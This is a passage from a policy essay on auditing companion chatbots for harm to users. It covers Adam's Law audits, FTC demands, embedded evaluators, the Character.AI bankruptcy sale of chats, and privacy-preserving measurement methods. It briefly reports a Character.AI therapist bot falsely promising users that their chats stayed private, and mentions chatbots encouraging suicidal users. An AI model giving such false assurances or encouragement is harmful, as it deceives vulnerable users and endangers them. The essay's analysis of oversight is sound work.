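These audits test compliance, so an auditor can find that a company has a crisis protocol and follows it without finding out how many suicidal children the protocol never reached. The law also requires companies to keep records of dangerous conversations for at least three years, but only once they have alerted a parent or know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats. If the software misses a child and nobody tells the company, this rule doesn't require it to keep the records that would show the miss.

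An earlier version of the bill called for more frequent audits, once a year, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In April 2026 an industry coalition wrote to the committee to oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it, though the coalition also called it an important step in the right direction (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). It is unclear whether lobbying made the audits less frequent. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

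A regulator can compel a company to hand over documents it would not volunteer. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such demands could reveal a warning that a company ignored, but they are less useful if the company never looked for harm, because there may be no documents to find.

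Assessors inside the company could ask for a new measurement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than relying on press releases, but an assessor who came to study whether a model deceives its developers may have neither the permission nor the training to judge whether it is making users ill.

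Research partnerships and donated chat logs can each fill gaps left by the other. OpenAI and MIT surveyed thousands of ordinary users for their study of emotional attachment, but this required OpenAI's cooperation. Moore's team used donated logs to analyse the chats of people in serious trouble, but couldn't tell how rare such cases were.

### Why people might not want anyone to look

Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody. Some of them could presumably ask only because it was private. A boy who thinks he is gay and lives with a violent father may have no one safe to talk to. He won't confide in a chatbot either if he believes somebody might read the conversation, even if nobody ever does.

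Fear of being reported could also make the measurements misleading. Suppose 1,000 suicidal teenagers confide in a chatbot, and the company introduces alerts that reach 30% of their parents. If 200 of the teenagers hear about the alerts and stop confiding, the families of 240 of the remaining 800 get a warning, while the 200 who stopped talk to nobody. The number of suicidal users in the company's logs drops by a fifth, which could be mistaken for a drop in the number of suicidal teenagers.

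Whether those teenagers as a group are better off depends on how much a warning helps and how much the lost conversations would have helped. Nobody has a good figure for either, or for how many would stop talking to the chatbot. The objection is strongest when the chatbot handles these conversations well. If it encourages suicidal users, losing the conversation might even help them.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, and they also do harm. A parent who gets a false alert may search a bedroom or read a diary. If a company calls the police, an officer may turn up at the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

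A correct alert can also be dangerous if the parent is the reason the child is desperate. Lecher reports that Adam's Law will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute gives companies a choice. When a threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The second option keeps the threat private from the parent, but it relies on the child to make the call, and the child may be in no state to decide.

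### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

A company that shows conversations to nobody may still lose control of them. Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Fortune, 2026) that the company put its platform up for auction along with the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

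Character.AI selected an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it didn't restrict what the buyer did with the data. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was the investment firm Octave, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

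Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*, 2026). The bid also covers the brand, the app and the AI models, so we can't tell from it what the chats alone are worth. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies the most alarming description of the deal, that it is selling user data to a data buyer. The company says the new owner will run the app and receive the chats so that users can still access them. It also says that no under-18s' accounts or data will transfer.

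If the court holds the parties to that, much of the objection will no longer apply, but some of it may. The attorneys general also objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who was 16 in 2024 now has an adult account, and so does a 14-year-old who lied about their age.

Users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes this exchange from a court filing. The attorneys general argue that the company itself promised not to sell personal data. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

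The privacy argument against outside audits is weaker than it first appears. Character.AI kept the chats to run its app, so keeping auditors out would have protected nobody. Deleting old chats would have protected users but also destroyed evidence of what the chatbots told them. From July 2027, Adam's Law will stop companies from selling children's personal information, but adults will have to rely on other laws.

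The case does count against some kinds of monitoring. Hong reports that the data for sale included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. A company that searches for suicidal users creates a list of people it thinks are suicidal. Many of them are not, and the list can leak or be sold with the company's other data.

### Looking without reading everything

Some methods reveal much less about individual users, and each of them misses something.

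*Aggregate statistics*, like those in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, give outsiders totals but no conversations. To protect people's identities, an analyst has to leave out very small groups, and a new kind of harm starts with only a few cases. The strange emails that reached OpenAI in March 2025 might not have appeared in such a report.

Measuring the chatbot's replies, as Microsoft's detectors do, avoids judging the users. But replies often repeat what the user has said, so measuring them can still expose private information. It also misses harm that depends on who is asking, since "Trust your own judgment" is fine advice for someone choosing a sofa but harmful for someone who has decided to stop taking antipsychotic medication.

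*Sampling with consent* respects users' wishes but misses people who refuse, and those in trouble may refuse more often. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are developing delusions. If 10% of them agree to share their chats and 30% of the other users do, the sample contains 10 users with delusions and 2,970 without. The sample would give a rate of about 0.3%, while the true rate is 1%. Asking people when they sign up, before anything has gone wrong, might reduce the bias.

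*Voluntary reports* intrude least on privacy, because someone chooses to make each one. Adam's Law will require companies that allow child users to accept incident reports from third parties, such as relatives, from July 2027, and the attorney general to open a public complaints system by 2028. But users who are happy with their delusions won't complain, and relatives can't report conversations they have never seen.

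Staged conversations don't intrude on any real user's privacy. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a test that the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, ran in October 2026. It registered four ChatGPT accounts to 13-year-olds in different countries, linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received nothing five days after the test ended.

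Neither explanation for the missing alerts in Common Sense Media's test fits these results. All four accounts had been linked for much longer than OpenAI's three hours, and two produced alerts without a long history of sensitive chats. Four accounts are too few to establish the real reason. Outsiders can find a failure this way, but they need access to the company's systems to explain it.

An assessor inside the company could combine several of these methods. The assessor, not the company, would draw a random sample, run the company's classifier on it, and read a few hundred excerpts with the names removed. The assessor would take only totals and error rates off site. Adam's Law already lets companies require that auditors work on the premises and take limited notes. A stranger would read part of a private conversation from each of a few hundred people, a real intrusion but a small one compared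 with the reading that companies' own reviewers already do. The assessor would still miss whatever happened after the user closed the app.

Closer oversight of the large chatbots could also push people toward chatbots with less oversight. Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its audits until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most small companion apps. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted from state rules. And Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a model someone runs on their own computer leaves no logs with any provider.

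In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). The company can't tell from its own logs whether those teenagers gave up chatbots or switched to another one. If the users with the most to hide move from audited chatbots to unaudited ones, the audited companies will report less harm even if no one is safer.
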